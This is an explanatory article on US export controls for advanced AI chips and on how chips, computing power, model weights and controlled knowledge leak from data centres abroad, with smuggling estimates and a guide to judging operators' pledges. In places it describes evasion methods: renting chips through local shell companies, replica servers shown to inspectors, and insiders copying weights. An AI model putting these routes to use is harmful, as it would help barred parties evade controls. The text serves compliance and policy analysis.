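# Technology leaks from AI data centres and the pledges meant to prevent them

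## AI data centres, restricted chips and export rules

An AI data centre houses large numbers of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. American firms, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the most capable of these chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Buyers in many other countries can still obtain them, some freely and some under licence, and the Gulf states and Southeast Asia have become important markets. In return for access, companies and governments there have pledged to keep the chips, their computing power and the models they run from parties that US rules bar from obtaining them. A technology leak occurs when such a party obtains any of these.

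### From chip to cluster

Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at the same time. Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of such calculations. A server typically contains eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers go into racks, which are metal cabinets about two metres tall. Some newer racks connect 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them as one machine. Racks joined by fast links form a cluster, and developers train the largest models on clusters of tens of thousands of chips or more.

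The size of the hardware affects how a leak can happen. A server fits on a pallet, and its owner can move it to another country within days. A cluster is much harder to move, but a customer on another continent can log in and use it, which the industry calls remote access.

### The companies involved

A single facility may involve seven different companies, and a pledge from one of them does not by itself bind the others.

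| Party | What it does |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs the chip and sells it; a contract factory, often in Taiwan, makes it |
| Server builder | Assembles chips into servers and sells complete machines |
| Reseller | Buys servers and sells them on, sometimes to another reseller |
| Chip owner | Holds title to the hardware, and may be an investor that never enters the building |
| Site operator | Runs the building, its power, cooling and physical security |
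| Cloud provider | Rents out the chips' computing power over a network |
| Tenant | Rents space or computing power, and may sublet it |

The largest cloud companies fill several of these roles at once. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, may own its servers but keep them in somebody else's building, and its tenant may have customers of its own. Information about the chips and their users is therefore split among several companies. The site operator can count the racks but often cannot see what work is running on them. The cloud provider knows who holds its accounts but may not know who owns those account holders. A chip designer that sold through two resellers may not know which country its chips are in.

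Robson (2025) warns in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* that export controls can affect operators that only host other people's servers. Even a non-American operator may face liability if restricted GPUs or sanctioned users turn up in its facility, including through a tenant's sub-tenants.

### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to control exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that it falls within BIS's jurisdiction. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the phrase covers everything inside the United States, all US-origin items "wherever located", foreign products that contain more than a set share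 of controlled American content, and certain foreign products made with American technology or software.

AI chips often fall under the last of these headings, the foreign direct product rule, because most are made outside the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product made wholly abroad, with no American parts, can come under the EAR because its maker used American design software or equipment designed in the United States.

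Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Each controlled item has a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

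Some restrictions apply to particular companies. Exporters need a licence to supply anyone on the Entity List, which names firms and people the US government regards as a threat to its security or foreign policy. Because the list works by name, a business can leave it by changing owners. The Chinese technology company Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which could then deal with American suppliers again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later BIS (2025) suspended the extension until 9 November 2026, so anyone screening a buyer after that date has to check whether BIS has prolonged the suspension.

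A licence is permission for a particular transaction. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or a case-by-case decision. It can also attach conditions. Mondaq reports that licences for the Middle East usually forbid companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, to use the chips on site or over a network. A licence exception is a standing permission written into the EAR, which an exporter may use without applying for a licence if the transaction meets its terms.

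BIS's jurisdiction stays with an item after its first sale, so a later owner needs any authorisation the EAR requires before shipping or transferring it. BIS defines a re-export as a shipment or transfer of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, or to a foreign national. A Singaporean company that sells a server subject to the EAR to a buyer in China is therefore making a re-export, although neither party is American. The rules also cover a change of hands within one country, which counts as an in-country transfer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a controlled chip made abroad remains subject to the EAR after it is built into a foreign board or server.

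The rules also bind buyers and users. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, store, use, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A data centre that knowingly buys smuggled GPUs therefore breaks US law, even if the chips left the United States long before. Robson puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal cases can bring up to 20 years in prison.

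The penalties can be heavy. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, sent machines worth about $126 million to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List, without a licence. It agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). A small reseller abroad is much harder to deter than a large company with a great deal to lose, because it can close and reopen under another name.

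### The chip rules from 2022 to May 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2024), BIS put them into force before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling. The rule was aimed mainly at China and Macau, and it covered a chip only if both its processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips were high. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These were versions of its restricted A100 and H100 with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

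In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test. The revised rule relies on total processing performance (TPP), the chip's operation rate in trillions per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. This exceeds the main threshold of 4,800, which is set out in Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The rule also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, roughly TPP per square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match a large one.

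BIS had seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert restricted items or gain access to them, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The same revision therefore required exporters to get a licence for some forty more countries from November 2023, among them the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Vietnam. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) records a presumption of approval for most of these countries and a presumption of denial for China and the rest of Group D:5. BIS also began to require a licence for any company that was headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the company operated. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not among the new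 countries. A buyer there without such a parent generally needed no licence until November 2026, when BIS issued its rule on remote access and added licence requirements for all four.

The most ambitious scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required authorisation for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners had broad exemptions, and arms-embargoed countries faced near-certain refusal. Every other country received a quota of computing power, and BIS would presume approval until the country reached its quota and refuse applications after that. Trusted data-centre operators could get a general authorisation. Under BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a company authorised to build around the world had to keep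 at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could install no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. The rule also covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which in its view would have burdened American firms and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The older controls stayed in force.

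The administration later relaxed one of those controls for Chinese buyers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective that January, moved the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for end users in China and Macau. Applicants had to show, among other things, that the recipient screened its customers and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than at a subsidiary in Malaysia.

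The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also left exporters unsure for a year whether the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents still applied. The rule had moved that requirement into a new part of the EAR, beside the worldwide licensing that BIS now declined to enforce. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the requirement dated from 2023 and still applied. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), issued in June, confirmed that it covers servers and other products containing the chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the guidance came directly after GAO had found that BIS never completed the notifications to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required.

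Some exporters may have shipped chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries in the belief that they needed no licence. Mondaq (2026) advises firms to review such sales and consider disclosing them. BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using their existing chips until further notice, but did not define the term. BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, though it had eased the rules for the United Arab Emirates that July.

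### The case for restriction and the case against

The American government justifies its chip restrictions mainly on military grounds. China pursues what it calls military-civil fusion, a policy of turning commercial advances to military use, so a chip sold to a civilian firm may end up serving the armed forces. BIS has linked advanced chips to AI for weapons systems, and in its 2025 announcement it added cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the development of chemical or biological weapons. Chips are also easier to control than the other inputs to AI, because few companies can design or make them and they are physical objects, whereas a published algorithm can spread widely within hours.

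Opponents reply that tight limits push American firms' customers towards Chinese suppliers. The American industry's trade association told BIS that overseas markets bring in more than 80 per cent of US semiconductor sales, and that this income pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead (SIA, 2024). But the figure covers all semiconductors, so it gives little indication of how much income the AI chip rules put at risk. The Congressional Research Service also reports the view that controls encourage China to build its own industry, while continued sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American ones.

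The record in China only partly supports that view. Beijing set out to build a complete domestic chip industry in 2014, years before the controls, so restrictions may have hastened the drive for self-sufficiency but did not start it. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it. The argument is stronger for the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where buyers have less reason to favour Chinese chips but may turn to them if American supply is slow or uncertain. Washington has tried to discourage that too, with BIS warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risks violating the EAR because Huawei had probably developed or produced them in breach of it.

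Successive administrations have compromised by allowing sales to these buyers under conditions, which shifts the difficulty from controlling exports to monitoring how the data centres are used. A licence can forbid Chinese companies to use a cluster in Abu Dhabi, but staff at the operator or the cloud provider will be the first to know whether one is using it. American officials have jurisdiction over the chips but no general right to enter the data centre. BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed end users in China, and exporters' liability for what happens later often depends on what they knew. Once the chips are abroad, the exporting government relies on the other parties' promises and on how far officials can check them.

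## Deciding what counts as a leak

A company can prevent one kind of leak and still permit another, so nobody can check a promise against leaks without first deciding which events would break it. One kind is diversion, in which someone transfers a chip to a place, owner or user that its export authorisation does not allow. A barred party may also use a chip's computing power while the chip stays where it is. Someone may copy model weights or other secrets held at the site. Controlled technical knowledge may also pass to a foreign national, which US law can treat as an export to that person's home country.

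A leak can also occur without a violation. For several years Chinese companies could apparently rent chips that they had no right to buy, which gave them the computing power anyway.

### Moved chips

Diversion gives the new holder the physical chip, to use for any purpose for the rest of its working life without having to rent from a foreign owner. American officials have little prospect of recovering a chip from China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026). However, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

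This kind of leak leaves the most evidence, including an empty place in a rack, a shipment in customs data and often an advertisement in China, because resellers have to find buyers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling but does not prove it, because importers and exporters often record the same goods under different countries for innocent reasons.

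Outsiders can sometimes detect chips in use, too. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom. It used an Nvidia monitoring program that is often reachable from outside a data centre, sometimes without a password. Lava could not tell which building held the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

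The law is clearest on diversion, because the long-standing licence requirements apply to the shipment of the chip itself. Responsibility becomes harder to assign after several resales. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a reseller sells the chips, unless those companies have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. An exporter that notices a warning sign must look into it, and cannot protect itself by avoiding the information.

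### Computing power used by a barred party

A barred party that logs in to a cluster abroad gets computing time but not the hardware. The provider can close the account the same day, so this is the easiest leak to stop. But the customer keeps whatever it has already made, so three months of training may leave it with a finished model. Losing access still seems to hurt developers. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, delayed its model releases in late 2026 because it had less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

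Such a rental does not go through customs, and no hardware goes missing. It leaves traces in invoices, account records and electricity use, but companies that profit from the rental hold most of this evidence.

The rules changed in November 2026. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad that gives more than a small cluster's worth of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. It can also affect chips already in place, because an operator that later begins to serve such customers on that scale must obtain authorisation, according to National Law Review.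 A violation can therefore begin when a new tenant signs a contract, even if no chips are delivered.

BIS also maintains that some of this renting was illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule restricted chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads those words as covering a data centre whose main users are such companies, according to National Law Review (2026). But in October 2023 BIS wrote that it was concerned about China using rentals to get around the controls and was still considering a regulatory response, as Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* recounts. BIS therefore probably did not believe at the time that its rule banned the practice. Even so, an operator with old Chinese contracts cannot assume that they were lawful.

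The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore still rent access to chips in Virginia, even though its provider in Malaysia now needs a licence to offer the same access.

### Copied weights and other secrets

Model weights are stored in files that can be copied. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Whoever copies it gets the result of the training run without paying for the chips, the electricity or the failed experiments. The owner still has the original, so an inventory will not show a loss, and nobody can recall the copy. Training code, unpublished methods and customers' data can be stolen in the same way.

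If the site kept logs of who opened the files or records of unusual traffic leaving the network, these may reveal the copying. But an insider who uses a legitimate account and carries the files out on a portable drive may leave very little evidence.

Export law now protects model weights less than it briefly did on paper. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights when it rescinded the rule in November 2026. Stealing weights can still be a crime under trade-secret and computer-misuse laws, but a company that pledges only to comply with the EAR now promises little about protecting them.

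### Knowledge that passes to a person

The EAR controls "technology" as well as goods, meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce, use or repair a controlled item. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A release in another country to a citizen of a third country is a deemed re-export. A release can consist of a conversation, a set of drawings, or an inspection of equipment that reveals how it works, even if nothing leaves the building.

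Nobody can make a person forget what they have learned, so a leak of knowledge is permanent. It is also hard to detect. A site may record who opened which documents and attended which training courses, but a conversation beside a rack leaves no record.

Fewer releases break the law than many operators assume. The EAR do not cover published information. The 2023 chip rules also exempted deemed exports from their licence requirement for advanced-chip technology. BIS amended the same part of the EAR in November 2026, so operators should check the current text before relying on the exemption. In any case, it covers only what a foreign employee learns, and sending the documents to China is an ordinary export.

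### Hard cases

A Chinese company rented Nvidia servers in Malaysia in early 2025. Its engineers flew there in March with hard drives of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Fortune (2025). The company's Singapore subsidiary had signed an earlier rental agreement. Tom's Hardware reports that when Singapore began to scrutinise such deals, the Malaysian provider asked its client to register a company locally. The user remained the same under the new name on the contract.

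This was a leak of computing power, because a Chinese company obtained the use of chips that it could not have imported. No chips moved, no American secrets left the site, and the engineers came in person rather than connecting remotely. Whether it was also a violation depends on dates and details. At the time, most of the industry regarded such rentals as lawful. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for companies headquartered in China could be a sign of a forbidden weapons or military-intelligence use, and that foreign firms doing such training could end up on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Under the November 2026 rule, whether the supplier needs a licence depends on where the parent company is headquartered and on the amount of computing power. A purchase of the same servers by the subsidiary would have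 required a licence since 2023.

Suppose a Malaysian operator employs an engineer with Chinese citizenship to replace failed network cards. If the engineer works from a published manual, no controlled technology changes hands. If the server builder supplies unpublished design documents or firmware source code, the operator has to consider whether sharing them with the engineer would be a deemed re-export. The engineer also has physical access to the storage drives and chips, and might copy the drives or remove the chips, but so might a Malaysian colleague. A pledge to exclude staff of certain nationalities therefore addresses the transfer of knowledge but does very little to prevent theft.

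A broken chip is harmless once shredded. Until then it remains subject to the EAR, and sending it to a recycler in another country is a re-export. It may have only a failed power component or memory stack, in which case a skilled workshop could repair it or use it for parts. Broken servers could also be used to deceive inspectors. US prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Super Micro case showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and a genuine broken server would make a better decoy. An operator should therefore keep failed chips in its inventory until somebody has witnessed their destruction.

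Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites people interviewed by the Financial Times who said that the two companies, among China's largest technology firms, have trained parts of their leading models on leased Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Alibaba releases the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. The release itself is not a leak, because the weights were Alibaba's own and published information is outside the EAR. Any leak took place earlier, when the company used the chips. The Diffusion Rule tried to address such use by presuming that certain rentals would end in an unlicensed export of controlled weights. With that presumption gone, regulators have to look at who used the computing power, regardless of where the finished model goes.

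### Why distillation needs no breach

A competitor can learn a good deal from a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many prompts, records the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own products. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) uses "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary.

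Distillation requires only accounts, which a competitor may open under false names or through intermediaries. The chips and encrypted weights stay in the data centre, and guards can do their jobs properly without preventing it. Only the company that serves the model is likely to notice, from the pattern of the prompts. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and some developers now conceal their models' intermediate reasoning, which is valuable training material.

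The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that the United States had about 16 times China's computing power for training AI, but that the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. The institute named distillation as one of the main reasons, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report; China has rejected the American accusations. If the institute is right, distillation would remain a substantial route to American technology even if every data centre complied perfectly. But a distilled or stolen model still needs chips to serve millions of users, so hardware controls would limit how widely its new owner could deploy it.

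### How many chips have reached China

Published estimates of smuggling run from tens of thousands of chips to well over a million. Some count chips and others count H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100. The newer B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. The computing power smuggled could therefore rise sharply from 2024 to 2025 even if the number of chips rose only modestly.

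Later estimates build on CNAS (2025), which multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found in China by a plausible volume per seller and ran the calculation many times with different values. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added a simulation for 2025. News of the Super Micro indictment arrived while Zakaria was working on the estimate, and Zakaria raised the 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents as a result.

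Epoch AI estimated the quantity using evidence from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export estimate, it compiled indictments and press investigations that allege the loss of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for false or overstated claims, then raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese estimate, it modelled the resale market, much as CNAS had done, and reached about 700,000. Its final figure of 660,000 combines the two estimates and would amount to about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

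The highest and most recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. The firm gave no chip count, but Tom's Hardware divided the total by each chip's rated power to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Either number would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range in computing power, but the estimate covers a longer period, and the count would fall if the 1.5 gigawatts include power for cooling and the rest of the server.

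| Source | Period | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

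Another figure, 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026, rests on the Institute for Progress's assumption that smugglers would take 4 per cent of planned American output, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

Direct counts are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that works from public records, found 56 restricted chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. These are minimums, because the group counted only chips named in the documents. Nvidia cites figures of this sort when it calls diversion insignificant, at less than 0.5 per cent "in recent court cases". Court cases include only detected smuggling, whereas Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

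The models depend heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody knows. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's median estimate of the rate is about 25 per cent, based partly on experience with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The study's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

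Agreement among the three modelled estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Figures in case files can also be misread. The Super Micro indictment gives two, $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary and at least $510 million of shipments diverted to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against treating them as one amount.

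Smuggling has clearly been large enough to matter, and it probably grew from 2024 to 2025. The totals don't show whether a particular operator is honest, or how many of the chips work together in clusters big enough to train a leading model. They also exclude all chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

### Which leak to worry about most

Those who put diversion first can point to its estimated scale and to how lasting the loss is, since later American rules cannot reach a chip already in Shenzhen. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training computing power China acquired in 2024, though its range was 1 to 40 per cent.

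Others think renting matters more. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. In November ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's total supply but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected remote access to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

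The ranking is probably right but not certain, because ChinaTalk's April ranges, 194,000 to 1.3 million for smuggled chips and 600,000 to 1.8 million for rented ones, overlap a good deal, and its estimate of the rented share fell from over a third to a fifth when it changed its model. The routes also affect each other. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, expects the new licence requirements to push smuggling into other countries and the rental rule to push Chinese customers towards data centres in Virginia.

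Concern about stolen weights rests more on reasoning than on recorded cases. A single theft could transfer, in an afternoon, a model that took a very large cluster to train. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the think tank CSIS, warns that hosting weights abroad raises the risk. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese developers will try harder to steal weights now that they can rent fewer chips. If they do, restricting one route to the technology, chip rental, would increase the risk of theft.

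For someone judging a single data centre, the national ranking matters less than what the site holds and whom it serves. A site that bought its servers through a chain of resellers should pledge to keep an inventory by serial number, admit inspectors, and seek approval before it sells, moves or scraps a chip. Those pledges would not have stopped the Malaysian rental, because the chips never moved. A neocloud with customers across Asia should pledge to establish who ultimately owns each customer, hold its resellers to the same duty, and cut off any barred user. If an American developer keeps its newest model at a site in the Gulf, the most valuable pledge covers who can access the weights and how soon the developer will learn of an intrusion. The developer has to make part of that pledge itself, because it decides which models to send. A site that handles controlled documents should also pledge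 to check the citizenship and residence of staff before they receive the documents, and to record who does.

Each pledge needs a matching check, and the export rules do not supply one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the controls assume diversion and remote use can be detected but do not provide the means to detect them. Avellar and Grunewald list checks that could be working within about a year. They rate physical inspection and timing-based location tests as highly effective, and customer checks and audits of rented capacity as moderately effective. Their list covers only where chips are, who has them and what they are used for, so the last two rows below rely on ordinary security practice.

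| Kind of leak | Check that could detect it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A chip is moved | Count on site against serial numbers; test of location from the chip's response time | Convincing replicas; chips still in transit or storage |
| A barred party uses the computing power | Checks on who owns each customer; audit of the capacity each customer receives | Shell companies; a user who spreads work over several providers |
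| Someone copies weights or other secrets | Access logs; monitoring of data leaving the site | An insider with a valid account and a portable drive |
| Controlled knowledge passes to a person | Records of who received controlled documents or source code, compared with citizenship and residence | Conversation and observation |

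## Reading a pledge: who promises what, and what follows if it is broken

A check on a data centre is of little use unless someone has the right to carry it out and the operator loses something by failing it. A pledge has to establish both conditions, but many include neither. On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under American investigation over suspected diversion, announced that it "is committed to demonstrating through concrete actions that it operates responsibly", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The company gave no specific actions or dates. Twelve days later the US government added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports.

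### Seven things to look for

Anyone judging a pledge can start by looking for seven things in the text and writing "not stated" wherever one is missing.

| What to find | What makes the pledge weaker |
|---|---|
| Who promises | The signatory controls neither the chips nor the choice of customers |
| To whom | The promise is to the public, and no one in particular can enforce it |
| Which chips and sites | The text has no list, or covers only one purchase |
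| For how long | The promise ends with a contract, or when US rules change |
| With what evidence | The company offers a policy document instead of serial numbers or customer records |
| Who may check | Only the company itself, or an auditor it can dismiss |
| What the penalty is | The loss is smaller than the profit from a breach |

The choice of verb also matters, because "will not" creates a duty that someone can breach, whereas "is committed to" and "will endeavour to" create a weak duty or none.

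It also helps to compare a pledge with existing law, because a promise to do what the law already requires adds little. In 2014, according to its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, BIS generally stopped attaching licence conditions that duplicated the EAR, such as a ban on re-export without authorisation.

### From press statement to government agreement

A company can withdraw a press statement at any time, and a government that relied on it has no claim. The main legal restraint is that a listed company may be liable to its investors if the statement is false. Even a firm denial can be narrower than it looks. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. YTL Power called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and said that it provided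 space, power, cooling and connectivity, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The denial covers the transfer of chips but not who was using them.

A contract term gives the other signatory the power to enforce it. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes the limit as 49 per cent of new business. Suppose a provider rents out 10,000 chips, 8,000 to Chinese companies, and then adds 2,000. Under the first wording, it must cut its Chinese customers to 5,880 of the 12,000 chips. Under the second,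 it may let them keep their 8,000 and rent them 980 of the new ones, for a total of 8,980.

Only Nvidia can enforce this term, and it may lose sales by doing so. The parties can also waive the term privately, and it normally expires with the contract. It does not bind a tenant or sub-tenant who never signed it, unless the provider must put the same term into its own contracts. If a borrower puts up its servers as collateral and then defaults, its promise never to transfer them may conflict with the lender's right to seize them. Speedmatrix, for example, put up its IT equipment as collateral for financing from an Alibaba subsidiary, The Business Times reports.

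The November 2026 rule gives suppliers their own reason to insist on such terms. Holland & Knight explain that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use if a data centre cannot or will not describe its customer checks.

Some licence exceptions in the EAR require a written assurance from the buyer, who need not supply any evidence with it. One of these, BIS's *§ 740.6 Technology and software under restriction (TSR)*, lets exporters send certain technology and software to many countries without a licence. The importer must first promise in writing that, without BIS authorisation, it will not "release the technology to a national of" countries in groups that include China, Iran and Cuba. It must make a similar promise about certain products made with the technology. The assurance can be a letter or part of a licensing agreement, but the agreement must state that the importer will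 honour the promise even after the agreement expires. An exporter that cannot obtain the assurance must apply for a licence and explain why it could not obtain it.

The assurance makes it hard for the importer to claim ignorance later. In a filing reproduced by omb.report, BIS points out that an importer who gives one acknowledges a duty to comply with the EAR. But the exception gives nobody a right to inspect. It also covers only technology and software, so a data centre might give an assurance for a controlled program or manual, but not for its chips.

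A licence condition has the force of US law. The licensee, usually the exporter, is responsible for every condition except those directed at other parties, whom it must notify in writing. A false or misleading statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. BIS can revoke a licence without notice and order the return of a shipment already on its way. If a violation looks imminent, BIS can also temporarily deny a company all export privileges under CustomsMobile's *§ 764.6*, but none of these powers physically recovers a chip already installed abroad.

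A licence normally lasts four years, but a change in the rules can end its conditions earlier. Once the chips qualify for a licence exception or need no licence, the exporter and the foreign buyer are "no longer bound by these conditions". G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, can buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). The conditions on its earlier licences may therefore have lapsed, unless the new rule or another agreement repeats them. The chips would remain subject to the EAR, but a duty to admit auditors or file reports could end with the condition that created it.

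An agreement between governments could be the strongest kind of pledge, because a government can pass laws, search warehouses, stop containers at the border and admit foreign inspectors. But enforcement is mostly political. One state can seldom take another to court over a shipment of chips, and a new government may lose interest in its predecessor's promise. Governments also sign many texts that create no duties, and an ordinary licence condition is worth more than a text of that kind.

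### The Pax Silica declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that cooperates on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. It began in December 2025 with a declaration, and the text accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025). On technology leaks, the signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their respective policies to "protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence, or control".

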